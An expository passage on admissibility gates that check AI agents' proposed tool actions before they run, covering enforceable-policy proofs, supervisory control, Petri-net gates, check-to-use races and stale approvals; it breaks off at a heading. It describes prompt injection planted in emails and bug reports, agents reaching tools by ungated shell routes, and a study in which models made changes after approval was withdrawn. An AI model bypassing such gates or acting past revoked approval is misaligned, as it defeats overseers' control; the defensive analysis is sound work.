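# Checks that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may proceed

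## What an admissibility check is, and how it differs from permissions and later review

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a database or a payment service. Businesses use agents to issue refunds, change cloud servers and move insurance files from one stage to the next. An admissibility check tests one such action after the agent proposes it and before it runs. The check compares the action and its exact arguments with the rules and the state of affairs at that moment, then decides whether the action may proceed. The component that runs the check is called the gate. The check comes between two older controls: organizations decide in advance which tools an agent may use, and they inspect logs and results afterwards.

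### From model output to effect

A language model produces only text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a description of each tool, including the tool's name and arguments, and wrap it in an ordinary program that reads its output. When the output contains a request in the agreed format, such as a tool named "refund" with an order number and the amount 250, the program calls the matching function and passes the result back to the model as text. Until the program calls that function, the request is only a proposed action. The action's effect is the change it makes in the world once it runs, including sending data that nobody can get back. The commit is the moment when an allowed proposal becomes an effect.

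In the simplest agents, the request leads directly to the call. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a paper on the author's own gate software, criticizes such agents for combining proposal and execution in a single step. A gate separates them, and developers can put it in several places. It can be part of the program around the model, or a proxy in front of the server that hosts the tools, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The payment service can also run its own check when the call arrives. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, also keep the credentials away from the agent. A separate connector holds them and calls the target system only after the gate has issued a current allowance.

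That precaution is needed because an agent with a shell can often reach the payment service by a second route, such as a short script that sends the same web request. Complete mediation means that every route to an effect passes through the gate. Without it, the quality of the check hardly matters. Bhadane and colleagues list the ungoverned database edit among their eight failure modes but exclude it from their guarantee, because a gate cannot stop an action that never reaches it.

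A written instruction to the model ("never refund more than the customer paid") is not a gate either, because the model may not follow it. Outsiders may also override it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a customer's email. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, therefore requires access checks and approval gates to hold even when the model has obeyed a hidden instruction.

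Agents can describe the same action in different ways. In Fatmi's example, a request to put a payments service into production may be written as a plain sentence, a tool call with the verb "deploy", or a tool call with the verb "release". A rule that matches only "deploy" misses the other two. Faramesh therefore converts each proposal into a standard record of the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters and scope of impact, and the gate evaluates only that record. Much of the difficulty then lies in the conversion, because if the converter misreads a synonym, the gate applies a correct rule to a wrong description.

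### Admissibility as a function of state and action

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives the most compact definition. Let S be the set of possible states and A the set of actions an agent can propose. Admissibility is then a function

Adm : S × A → {true, false}

and an action a is admissible in state s when Adm(s, a) = true. The same action can be admissible in one state and inadmissible in another, so no list of good and bad actions can replace the function.

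Besides an account balance, the state s can include the policy in force, the approvals on file and the history of earlier actions. Fernandez's companion paper, *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), requires history, on the ground that a check confined to the current request cannot recognize an anomalous sequence. A $100 refund to a card may be routine the first time but not the twentieth time in an hour. The state can also include provenance, the record of where a value or instruction in a proposed action came from. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the gate receives this record along with the proposal, so it can tell whether an instruction came from the agent's principal (the person or organization the agent works for) or from a retrieved document.

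Adm has two values, but a gate needs three possible verdicts because it sometimes lacks the information to decide whether an action is admissible. It can allow the proposal, refuse it, or escalate it, which means holding it for another decision-maker. Fernandez writes the verdict as a function D(s, a) and calls D consistent with Adm if the gate allows only admissible actions and refuses only inadmissible ones. The gate escalates all other actions, and the system's state does not change while a proposal waits. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* turns this into a requirement that developers can test automatically. The run must halt and save its state before any side effect, and a simulated approval and a simulated rejection must each lead to the outcome given in the specification.

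Other designs use different names for much the same verdicts. Fatmi uses permit, defer and deny. Bhadane and colleagues have seven outcomes, most of which fit under the three verdicts. For example, "monitor" allows an action under observation, while "require_evidence" and "pause" hold it until a missing fact arrives or a condition clears. Their "rollback" is not a verdict on a proposal, because it directs recovery after an action has taken effect. That several groups arrived at a third verdict suggests that designers find yes and no too few, but it doesn't show that their gates' decisions are correct.

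Sometimes a gate cannot reach a sound verdict because a ledger does not respond or no rule covers the case. A fail-closed gate refuses the action whenever this happens. Some designs allow the gate to hold the action instead. In Fatmi's tests, all 200 runs with a timeout or an emergency stop ended in a denial or a deferral. Letting the action through keeps the business running but removes the protection when something has already gone wrong.

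### The $250 refund

Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $500. A customer paid $480 for an order and has already received a $300 refund. The customer writes again, and the agent proposes refunding another $250.

A permission check tests whether an agent may use a tool or resource at all, regardless of current circumstances. If an agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to $500, a proposed $250 refund passes the check. It would pass each time if the agent proposed the same refund ten times.

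The admissibility check looks up the order. For a refund of x dollars, a minimal rule is

Adm(s, refund x) = true if and only if x ≤ paid(s) − refunded(s).

Here paid(s) − refunded(s) is 480 − 300 = 180. Since 250 exceeds 180, the gate blocks the refund. If the agent had proposed the same $250 refund before the first one, the gate would have allowed it.

Without the gate, the money goes out, and some weeks later an accountant reconciling the books finds that the customer has received $550 on a $480 order. This is after-the-fact review, which means inspecting logs, outputs or results once the effect has occurred. The accountant can ask for the extra $70 back, write it off, or have someone correct the rule.

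| | Permission check | Admissibility check | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | The agent's identity, the tool, the $500 limit | The exact proposal and the order's payments and refunds at that moment | Logs and completed transactions, including how things turned out |
| When it acts | Before or at the call, without regard to the order's state | After the proposal and before the commit | After the effect |
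| Result in the example | Pass | Refuse: only $180 remains | Finds a $70 overpayment |
| What it can still change | Whether the agent can issue refunds at all | Whether this refund happens | Recovery of the money, and the treatment of later refunds |

A reviewer has time, sees the outcome, and can discover that the rule itself was wrong, which a gate applying that rule cannot detect. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for agents in regulated businesses, therefore uses both gates and review. It enforces hard limits before or during the action. An auditor program that runs afterwards can handle softer limits, such as a spending target over a period, and slow the agent down if it has overshot. This works where a small excess does little harm.

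The objection that an admissibility check is just a permission check with better inputs is partly right. Bhadane and colleagues point to existing forms of access control with changing conditions and continuing checks, and an ordinary policy engine could refuse the $250 refund if someone supplied it with the order's balance. Besanson concedes that such an engine can evaluate the rule, though a designer still has to decide which rule to write and where to run it. Fatmi's stronger claim, that no identity system can supply this kind of control, holds only for systems that consult only identity and fixed permissions. The useful distinction, which Bhadane and colleagues draw between an "API right" and "business standing", lies in the question the software must answer and the facts it receives.

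The refund rule also checks only what its author included. If the agent had proposed $180, the arithmetic would have worked even if the customer had returned nothing further and was owed nothing. A fuller rule would require a recorded return. Bhadane and colleagues concede that even then, this sort of check can establish whether the required facts are present, where they came from and whether they agree with one another, but not whether a well-supported judgment is right. Their design sends that question to a reviewer.

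### When the action is a recommendation or a change of stage

An agent may propose to move money, but it may also write a recommendation or ask to move a case forward. A recommendation proceeds when it is released to the person who will rely on it. A request to move a case forward proceeds when the case enters its next stage, with whatever powers and obligations that stage brings.

Bhadane and colleagues illustrate both with an invented insurance file for a commercial property with a total insured value of $8.2 million. A document parser has recorded three separate departures from the underwriting guidelines. The agent summarizes them as "one material issue" and recommends binding, which would commit the insurer to the policy. A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves.

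A gate on the recommendation would compare the summary with the record, find that the record has three exceptions and the summary only one, and hold the summary back before the underwriter saw it. This matters because a reader who has absorbed a misleading summary may not go back to the file. A gate on the stage change checks whether the conditions for binding are met. In the example, the rules require a senior signature at $8.2 million. The junior underwriter has access to the approval screen but lacks the authority to use it for this case, so the gate routes the file to a senior colleague.

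### Where the idea comes from

The gate derives from the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the study considered the threat of a malicious user who already had legitimate access. A reference monitor checks every reference by a program to data, a device or another program against a list of authorized references. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system, and found that it suspended its memory checks while running its own supervisor code. That code and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively. In *The Protection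 of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the "always invoked" requirement a general design principle called complete mediation. They also described the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which can be seen as an early form of the escalate verdict because it leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

The reference monitor concept covers where the gate sits but not what its rules contain. Anderson's list pairs users and programs with the things they may read, write or run, and has no entry for how much remains on an order. A rule about that amount resembles a database integrity constraint, which is a rule about the data itself, such as that stock may never fall below zero. The database tests the constraint at each change and rejects any change that would break it. Payment services have similar rules. According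 to Stripe's developer documentation page *Create a refund*, the refund call raises an error when the caller tries to refund more than is left on the charge. Stripe would therefore have stopped the $250 refund at the last step if the shop had paid refunds through it, but not if the shop had sent the money by bank transfer, because the constraint covers only the records of the service that enforces it.

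### Counting a gate's mistakes

Some gates apply fixed rules, and others rely on a judge model, a language model or classifier that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable. A judge model can weigh cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely. Its error rate can still be measured, and the error rate of fixed rules is worth measuring too, because the people who write them also overlook things.

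The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate stops. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. In statistics these are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Take some invented counts for 1,000 proposed actions:

| | Gate lets it through | Gate stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Unacceptable actions | 10 | 40 | 50 |

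The false-block rate is 19/950, or 2%, and the miss rate is 10/50, or 20%. Overall accuracy is 97.1%, only 2.1 percentage points above the 95% that a gate would score by allowing everything.

An agent may take fifty steps to finish a task. If each acceptable step has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 64% of faultless runs will be blocked at least once. The share of stops that are mistakes also depends on how many of the proposed actions are unacceptable. In the table, 19 of the 59 stops are mistakes, roughly a third. If only 5 actions in 1,000 were unacceptable and both error rates stayed the same, more than four stops in five would be mistakes, and the people handling them might soon start approving actions without checking them. An escalated action is also stopped, at least temporarily, so a gate can achieve a miss rate of zero by escalating everything and leaving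 the work to someone else. A study that reports the two error rates without the number of escalations therefore omits much of the burden the gate creates.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Error rates come mostly from benchmark experiments, in which researchers run agents and gates on a fixed set of tasks, often with attacks written beforehand. These experiments allow fair comparisons between gates, but the rates may not carry over to other tasks or to attackers who adapt. Proofs apply more generally, but only when their assumptions hold, for example about whether the state can change between check and commit. They establish what a gate of a given design is guaranteed to enforce or cannot enforce. People still have to check in practice whether a particular company's system meets those assumptions.

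Prototypes show that a design runs and how long it takes. Fatmi's took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision on a single Apple M1 machine, which suggests that speed is not a major obstacle for rule-based gates but doesn't show how they perform with real customers. Simulation results need closer reading. Besanson reports no violations of hard limits in a simulated purchasing task repeated with 50 random seeds, but the rules in that test were exact, so the design nearly guaranteed this result. Violations rose as Besanson added errors to the rules and their enforcement.

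Measurements of deployed products come closest to ordinary use, but they depend on someone labeling each action acceptable or not, and that is often the vendor. Comparisons with human approval provide a baseline, since people also approve actions they should have stopped. Published designs, including platform documentation, draft standards and laws, show what is intended or required but provide little evidence of performance. Incident reports prove that a given failure can happen and often explain how, but they can't show how often it happens because actions that went correctly aren't reported.

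## Proofs: which rules a check before execution can enforce

No gate can enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limit for a broad class of mechanisms that includes firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor. Such a mechanism monitors a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break the rule. Its decision can depend on the steps so far and the step the program is attempting, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

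### What a halting monitor can enforce

Computer scientists call the sequence of steps in a run a trace. Schneider shows that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after some finite number of steps.

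Rules of this kind are called safety properties, a technical term for "this bad thing never happens". "No customer receives more in refunds than they paid" is a safety property. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" is not, as a short trace shows:

pay(C), log, log, log, …

After pay(C), customer C has not been served, but the next step could be serve(C), so the monitor has no reason to halt the program. The same holds after every log entry. If the program keeps logging forever, it breaks the rule, but the monitor cannot detect this at any step. Halting the program before serve(C) guarantees a violation, because the run then ends with a paying customer unserved. Schneider's monitor can enforce a weaker rule, under which the program may do nothing after pay(C) except serve(C), but a program can satisfy that rule by stopping after pay(C).

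Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, because any violation then happens at a definite moment. A monitor can enforce the deadline if it's measured in program steps, but not if it's measured in seconds, because halting a program doesn't stop the clock.

Rules about leaking information fail the first condition. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on whether its text would have changed if the secret had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send no message after reading a file". Schneider writes this rule as a machine with two states. The machine moves from "no file read" to "file read" at the first read, and the second state has no move for sending. The monitor therefore also stops harmless messages. Any stricter rule will do for this purpose, including one that permits nothing.

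An agent's gate usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue, rather than ending the run. Schneider argued that adding this option doesn't change which rules a monitor can enforce, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a matching result for agents' tool calls. Ray requires that a gate never let a run break the rule and never block or alter an action in a run that obeys it. A gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognize which histories are still acceptable. Storing a running total per recipient and day is enough to enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and storing one bit that records whether access has been revoked is enough to enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access".

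Ray's other example is a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. The theorem covers this ban only if there is an error-free test for whether a text contains personal data. In practice a judge model has to be used for this test, and this theorem doesn't account for the model's mistakes.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a step or insert one. Ray illustrates the added power with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment.

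| The program proposes | The edit automaton releases |
|---|---|
| pay | nothing yet |
| confirm | pay, then confirm |

If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out, so the program keeps the rule. The edit automaton therefore enforces an "eventually" rule that no halting monitor can enforce.

Ray proves that a gate that must decide on each irreversible action as it comes can't do the same. If the gate allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the rule is broken and the payment can't be undone. If it refuses, it may have stopped a run in which the agent was about to confirm. Buffering also requires that the program can continue without the result of the held step. An agent normally reads the payment service's reply before choosing its next action, so it might never confirm while the payment is held.

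Escalation also delays an action, but not until the agent's next step, and Ray offers no separate theorem for it. Changing the rule is often easier. For example, "no payment before confirmation" is a safety property, which an ordinary gate can enforce.

### Events that no gate can refuse

A gate cannot stop many things, including Schneider's clock. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined his framework by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions it can only observe. In control engineering, Ramadge and Wonham had already built the theory of supervisory control on this distinction in the 1980s. A supervisor can forbid controllable events but not uncontrollable ones, so it has to refuse some actions that are harmless in themselves because an uncontrollable event could follow and cause harm.

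Suppose a customer disputes a charge with the card company and also asks the shop for a refund. The card company may reverse the charge at any time, and the shop can't refuse, so the reversal is an uncontrollable event. In the forbidden state, the customer has received the money twice. The refund alone doesn't cause this, but a refund followed by a reversal does. A supervisor must therefore refuse the refund while the dispute is open.

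To compute such a supervisor, engineers list every reachable state and remove the forbidden ones. They then remove any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and any state from which the task can no longer finish. They alternate between these two tests until neither removes another state. The second test is needed because a supervisor that refused every action from some point on would be safe but would keep the task from finishing. The finished supervisor allows a controllable action if and only if it leads to a state that remains.

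The resulting supervisor is called maximally permissive because any other supervisor that is safe and keeps the task finishable refuses at least the same actions.

### A Petri-net gate for agents

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply this theory to agents. Their gate keeps the current state in a Petri net, a diagram in which "places" hold marks and actions consume and produce them. A mark might stand for an approval, a unit of budget or a free slot in the release calendar. An action can occur only if the marks it needs are present, and using an approval removes its mark. If there are no approvals at the start, then at every moment

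unspent approvals = approvals given − actions executed ≥ 0

so the agent can never execute more actions than people have approved. An "approved" flag in a database gives no such protection, because an agent can use the same flag repeatedly. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the file that the reviewer approved, which prevents the agent from spending the approval on a different file.

The gate allows a proposed action only if all four of these conditions hold:

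1. An interface can match the proposal to an action that the net assigns to this agent.
2. A validator accepts its content, for example by comparing a recipient with an approved list.
3. The marks that the action needs are present.
4. The supervisor permits the action in the current state.

Gu and Zhu's example is an agent that patches software, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human approval and releases the result. Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the bug description telling the agent to deploy immediately, and the agent proposes starting the rollout. The interface matches the proposal to the rollout action. Even if the validator accepts the proposal's arguments, the third condition fails, because a rollout consumes an approval and nobody has given one. The agent receives an error message, and the software stays as it was.

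Later the tests and the scan succeed, and a reviewer approves. With no freeze on releases, the same proposal meets all four conditions. The rollout uses up the approval and the calendar slot, so a second attempt would fail. The outcome is different if an incident freezes releases while the new version is staged, and the agent proposes publishing it. The necessary marks are all present, so the third condition holds, but the supervisor blocks the action because publishing during a freeze would put the system in a forbidden state.

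Gu and Zhu prove that if the supervisor is safe, no sequence of proposals and outside events can bring the net into a forbidden state. They then prove that the running system is also safe if four assumptions hold, and they give examples of how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The net and the real system start in matching states | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
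| Each real step matches the step recorded in the net | The interface treats deleting the production database as deleting a test copy |
| Every state that the net counts as acceptable really is | The designer left credential leaks off the list of forbidden states |
| Every consequential action and outside event passes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service from a shell, or nobody reports a freeze |

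The second assumption also requires that nothing change between the check and the effect, which Fernandez's atomicity theorem addresses. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the most error-prone part. Withholding credentials from the agent can block the shell route, but no sandbox can make an outside system report an incident in time.

The theorem covers which actions occur, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu state that the net and the supervisor do not check whether an action's arguments are malicious. An approved patch may contain a backdoor, and a permitted email may carry a password to a recipient the attacker chose. They leave such cases to the validator, which they don't analyze, and to the tests and human reviews in the workflow.

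Their simulation adds little to the proof, because the net already makes a rollout without approval impossible. The gate let through no unauthorized deployment in 10,000 runs at each setting, with hidden instructions appearing at rates of up to 50%. A script produced the proposals, so the test doesn't show how a language model would react to being refused. The gate also refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. The script then went on to the next step, but a real agent might abandon the task.

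Each refusal, even a correct one, requires another call to the model for a new proposal. Gu and Zhu show that a maximally permissive supervisor, which forbids as little as possible, can refuse more often than a stricter one. For example, an agent might be able to go straight to its goal or pass through a side room with one safe exit and one forbidden exit. If it proposes entering the room half the time and, once inside, proposes the forbidden exit nine times in ten, the maximally permissive supervisor lets it in and then refuses an average of 4.5 proposals per run. A supervisor that keeps the agent out of the room refuses an average of one.

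These averages assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, which is doubtful for a language model. A wrong estimate of the agent's behavior makes the stricter supervisor inefficient but not unsafe, because the supervisor only removes permissions.

### Replacing an unsafe action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so without safeguards it will also try harmful ones. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding to prevent this. A shield sits between the learner and its environment and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If a robot chooses to drive into a wall, the shield sends the command to stop instead. Other shields remove the unsafe options before the learner chooses. According to Ray, shields depend on a finite model of the environment and a reliable test of which states are unsafe, as the Petri-net supervisor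 does.

Ray shows that letting a gate substitute actions doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. Substitution can make the gate less of a hindrance, provided that the replacement also obeys the rule. Stopping is often a sensible replacement for a robot's action, but business actions rarely have such an obvious one. A gate could cut the $250 refund to the $180 still available, but the customer may be owed nothing, and the agent may still promise $250 unless the gate reports the change to it. If the gate refuses the action and returns the reason, the agent or a person can decide what to do instead.

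### What the guarantees presuppose

Fatmi's Faramesh helps show how much a proof depends on before anyone writes a rule. For example, Faramesh must convert any two proposals with the same effect into the same standard record, called a canonical form, so that rewording a proposal can't change the verdict. Faramesh then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of that record, and the program that executes actions accepts only a signed permit tied to the hash.

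In Fatmi's sample trace, three versions of one email request that differ in field order or by an added empty field yield the same hash. Such differences are easy to remove, but to treat "release" and "deploy" as the same operation, somebody has to write a vocabulary that equates them. For arbitrary shell scripts, no program can always decide whether two have the same effect. Fatmi assumes, without proof, that the conversion to a common form succeeds.

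He also argues that a gate working on raw proposals cannot be deterministic, but this claim is too strong. A fixed program always returns the same verdict on the same text in the same state, though without a canonical form it may return different verdicts on two wordings of the same action.

The second requirement is complete mediation. In Fatmi's tests, direct calls to a tool, calls through a different software library and reused permits each failed in all 10,000 attempts. But his summary measure, the share of execution attempts that did not run without a valid permit, was 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that he deliberately injected, which is hard to reconcile with an executor that rejects everything lacking a permit. The proofs require a value of exactly 1, and tests of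 known routes can't establish that because there may be a route that nobody thought to test.

The third requirement, fail-closed behavior, follows from Schneider's result. A refused action has no outside effect, and a safety property forbids only bad effects, so refusing can't violate the property. Ray models a refusal as a step that does nothing, and notes that this leaves out delays, retries and whatever the agent learns from being refused.

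A check can't block outside events, so refusing all further actions protects the system only if it is already in a state from which those events alone can't cause harm. Gu and Zhu's gate stops admitting actions and calls a human when it receives an event that doesn't fit its model, but an unreported event doesn't trigger this response.

### The written rule and the intended rule

All these proofs cover the rule as written, but the people who rely on the gate care about what they meant. Schneider raised this objection himself. "Send no message after reading a file" protects the files only if the definition of sending includes every way to send a message, and some of those ways may lie deep inside the system. An agent with a shell has a great many ways to send one. The $180 refund is the same kind of failure. It meets the arithmetic rule although the customer returned nothing, so proving that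 the gate enforces the rule perfectly wouldn't help.

Schneider replies that people can examine a formal rule in ways they can't examine an intention. They can derive its consequences, try it on particular cases or build a prototype, and compare the results with what they wanted. This kind of examination exposed a problem in Gu and Zhu's first designs for a release agent, in which a rollout went live as soon as the deployment system completed it. When they correctly classed that completion as uncontrollable, the computation showed that no safe supervisor could ever permit a deployment, because an incident might freeze releases after the rollout had started and the software would then go live during the freeze.

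The calculation first removed the states with a rollout under way, which also pointed to the cause. Gu and Zhu split the rollout into two steps, starting and publishing, so that the gate could still refuse the second. With that change, the supervisor could permit deployments safely. The flaw was in the deployment process itself, and testing the agent alone might never have exposed it.

This reply is good where parts of a specification conflict, but much weaker where something is missing. When Gu and Zhu treated the completion of a rollout as something the gate could refuse, the flawed one-step design passed the same computation. To catch the flaw, a person had to know how the deployment system behaved and label that event correctly. None of their versions would reveal a password hidden in the arguments of a permitted call, because nothing in the net represents it.

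## Proofs and prototypes: when the state changes between check and execution

The proofs in the last section assume that nothing changes between the check and the effect. That assumption often fails when several agents work on the same records. In the refund example, $180 of the customer's order is still refundable. Suppose two agents are answering separate emails from this customer, and each proposes a $120 refund.

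| Step | What happens | Still refundable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate checks agent A's proposal, finds that 120 ≤ 180, and allows it | $180 |
| 2 | The gate checks agent B's proposal, finds that 120 ≤ 180, and allows it | $180 |
| 3 | A's refund runs | $60 |
| 4 | B's refund runs | −$60 |

The shop pays out $240, which is $60 too much, even though the gate applied the right rule to a correct balance both times. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

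*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in agents built on language models, and used 66 realistic tasks. Combining three countermeasures (rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools) lowered the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

### The atomic-boundary theorem

Fernandez proves in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that shortening the gap between check and execution can't remove the problem. He models execution as a labeled transition system, a set of states connected by labeled arrows. Each label is either an agent action or an environment action, which is an uncontrollable event such as an administrator revoking a role or another agent changing the same record. A system preserves admissibility if, in every possible trace, each agent action a starts from a state s in which Adm(s, a) = true.

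In a split system, the check and the execution are separate arrows, so an environment action e can fall between them:

s₁ —check(a)→ s₁ with "allow" recorded —e→ s₂ —execute(a)→ s₃

For the two refunds, let a be B's refund and e be A's. The gate checks B's refund in s₁, where $180 remains. A's refund then changes the state to s₂, where $60 remains. The system still executes B's refund because it has "allow" on record, although Adm(s₂, a) is false. Fernandez's own example is an agent that gets permission to write to a file just before another agent locks it.

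In an atomic system, a single transition determines both the verdict and the next state. Whichever refund comes first succeeds, and the other starts from a state with $60 left, so the gate rejects it.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The gate allows some admissible action, and some environment action can make an action inadmissible.
- The gate cannot prevent, delay or reorder environment actions.
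- In a split system, environment actions can occur at any point between check and execution.
- The gate sees the state at the moment of the check and cannot foresee later changes.

Fernandez uses the trace above to prove that, under these assumptions, every split system has at least one trace in which an inadmissible action runs, and no atomic system does.

The first assumption needs a small correction. As Fernandez writes it, the action that the gate allows and the action that becomes inadmissible may be different. The assumption therefore holds in a shop where refunds are always acceptable and deletions never are, even though a split gate would never make a mistake there. The proof needs a single action that is admissible in one state and inadmissible after an environment action. Fernandez clearly intends this, and adding it doesn't change the rest of the argument.

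The theorem rules out several fixes. A better rule doesn't help, because the rule already gave the right answer for the state it received. Reading the balance from a faster shared store shortens the gap, but the balance can still change after the read. It can also change after a second check just before execution, unless the check and the execution form one step.

### How much of the theorem is new

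Neither the race nor its remedy is new. Databases have long let programmers put a balance check and a deduction into one transaction, so that no other transaction can come between them. Fernandez agrees that locks and transactions can build an atomic boundary. He also argues that any mechanism that prevents the bad trace is an atomic boundary by definition. The theorem is therefore hard to dispute, but much of its content lies in the definitions.

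Fernandez argues, more usefully, that the policy check belongs inside the transaction along with the write. A company might use a distributed transaction so that several databases all record a payment or none does. If it consults a separate policy engine before that transaction starts, the policy's inputs can change before the payment is recorded. Fernandez therefore classes role-based permissions, Amazon's access-management service and the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar as split in their usual deployment. He notes that a policy engine can still supply the decision inside a larger atomic step.

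He classes his own Agent Control Protocol as atomic because it issues and uses up a single-use token in one ledger operation. That protects rules about the ledger, but a bank transfer happens outside it, so the token alone can't make the check and the transfer one step.

The theorem doesn't establish how often the race occurs. If nothing else can change the state between check and execution, or if the system holds a lock for the whole interval, the bad trace is impossible and a split gate is safe. Running only one agent isn't enough, because employees, scheduled jobs and customers may change the order too. A lock also stops only programs that must acquire it, and the card company's programs don't have to.

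### Approvals that go out of date

Escalation can lengthen the gap between check and execution from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the gate escalates A's $120 refund at ten o'clock, B refunds $120 at noon, and a manager approves A's request at three. The approval may have been correct under the conditions at ten, but only $60 is left by three.

Fernandez models escalation with a list of pending requests, each stored with the state in which the agent made it. An approved action runs in the state at the time of approval, which may differ from the stored one. He proves that escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the approval step is atomic, meaning that the system checks the action against the current state and executes it in one step. The manager can still take an hour to decide, and the gate then checks the approval along with the other facts at the commit.

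An approval can also lapse or fail to cover the action that runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 fixed security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action that ran. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one OpenClaw case, a user approved a command that ran a script, and the approval remained valid after the script was rewritten. The paper also found that two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain (in its approval component) and OpenHands (in its developer kit), execute approved calls without rereading the approval policy or the outside state.

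Models don't reliably make up for this. Santos-Grueiro told agents to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how many of 36 runs per model ended in an unauthorized change when the service itself didn't recheck.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
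|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 34 | 10 | 32 |

A notice helped all three models, but a status tool helped mainly the model that used it regularly. When the service rechecked under its own lock, no unauthorized change went through. As Santos-Grueiro points out, the experiment's design guaranteed this result, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

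Rechecking each fact separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. Approval 3 is live but covers version 7, while approval 4 covers version 8 but its owner has revoked it. A gate that checks separately for a live approval and for evidence naming the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval, and a machine-checked proof shows that this rules out such mixtures if the services issue their evidence honestly.

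Another problem arises when one service holds the approval and another makes the change, because the two may not share a transaction. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for the exact effect with an expiry time. The approval service issues it, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the change. If the approver withdraws approval before then, the reservation stays valid until it expires. This leaves a gap between approval and execution, but the designer can set its maximum length, apart from small differences between the two services' clocks.

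### Reject and rerun

Locking the order for the whole task would prevent the race, but an agent may work for hours, and nobody else could change the order during that time. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) instead adapts optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described for databases in 1981. A transaction reads and computes without locking anything. Before the transaction writes, the database checks whether the data the transaction read has changed. If so, the transaction starts again.

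In Salas's design, agents can compute whatever they like, but only a central service can commit an effect. Each proposal lists the facts and policies it relied on, along with the versions of the model, prompts, tools and verifier that the agent used. The verifier is a program that tests the proposal and its evidence against the current requirements. The central service then takes eight steps:

1. It authenticates the submitter and checks that the submitter may act on this task.
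2. It looks up the current versions of the facts and policies on the proposal's list.
3. It compares the listed model, prompt, tool and verifier versions with those now required.
4. If a change affects the task, it returns REJECT-STALE and tells the agent what to update.
5. Otherwise it runs the current verifier.
6. If the verifier rejects the proposal, the service returns REJECT-VERIFY and orders rework, a block or an escalation.
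7. If the verifier accepts it, the service reserves a unique identity for the effect and records the verdict together with a command to carry it out.
8. After sending the command, it records a receipt, or a failure that someone has to reconcile.

The version comparison, the verifier's result and the records in step 7 form one atomic unit. If A's refund commits first, the order has a new version, and B's proposal receives REJECT-STALE. B then rereads the order and finds $60. If it proposes $120 anyway, its information is current but the amount is too high, so it receives REJECT-VERIFY. The two verdicts call for different responses, since a stale proposal may have been sensible when the agent made it.

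If an agent resubmits an effect that the service has already decided, the service returns the earlier verdict and nothing runs twice. If the agent can't reach the service, it has to wait, because no local copy may decide instead. This fail-closed behavior means that an outage of the central service stops the business that depends on it.

Reruns also waste work. An agent that needs an hour for a case whose facts change every ten minutes might never finish. Salas suggests intermediate checkpoints and notices of changes but doesn't measure how much they help. Changes to unrelated records don't force a rerun if the proposal's list of relevant facts is complete. If the list omits one and that fact changes, the outdated proposal looks current, and only the verifier can still catch it.

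### The outbox

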